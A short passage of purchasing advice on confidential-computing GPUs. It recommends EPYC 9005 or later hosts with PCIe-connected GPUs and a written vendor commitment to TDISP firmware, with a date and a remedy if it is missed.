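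A company that has to buy hardware in the meantime can improve its chances of getting confidential GPUs later by choosing EPYC 9005 or later hosts and PCIe-connected GPUs. It can also ask for a written commitment to TDISP firmware, with a date and a remedy if AMD or the server maker misses it. Without that commitment, the GPUs are worth buying only if they justify their price as ordinary, non-confidential GPUs.
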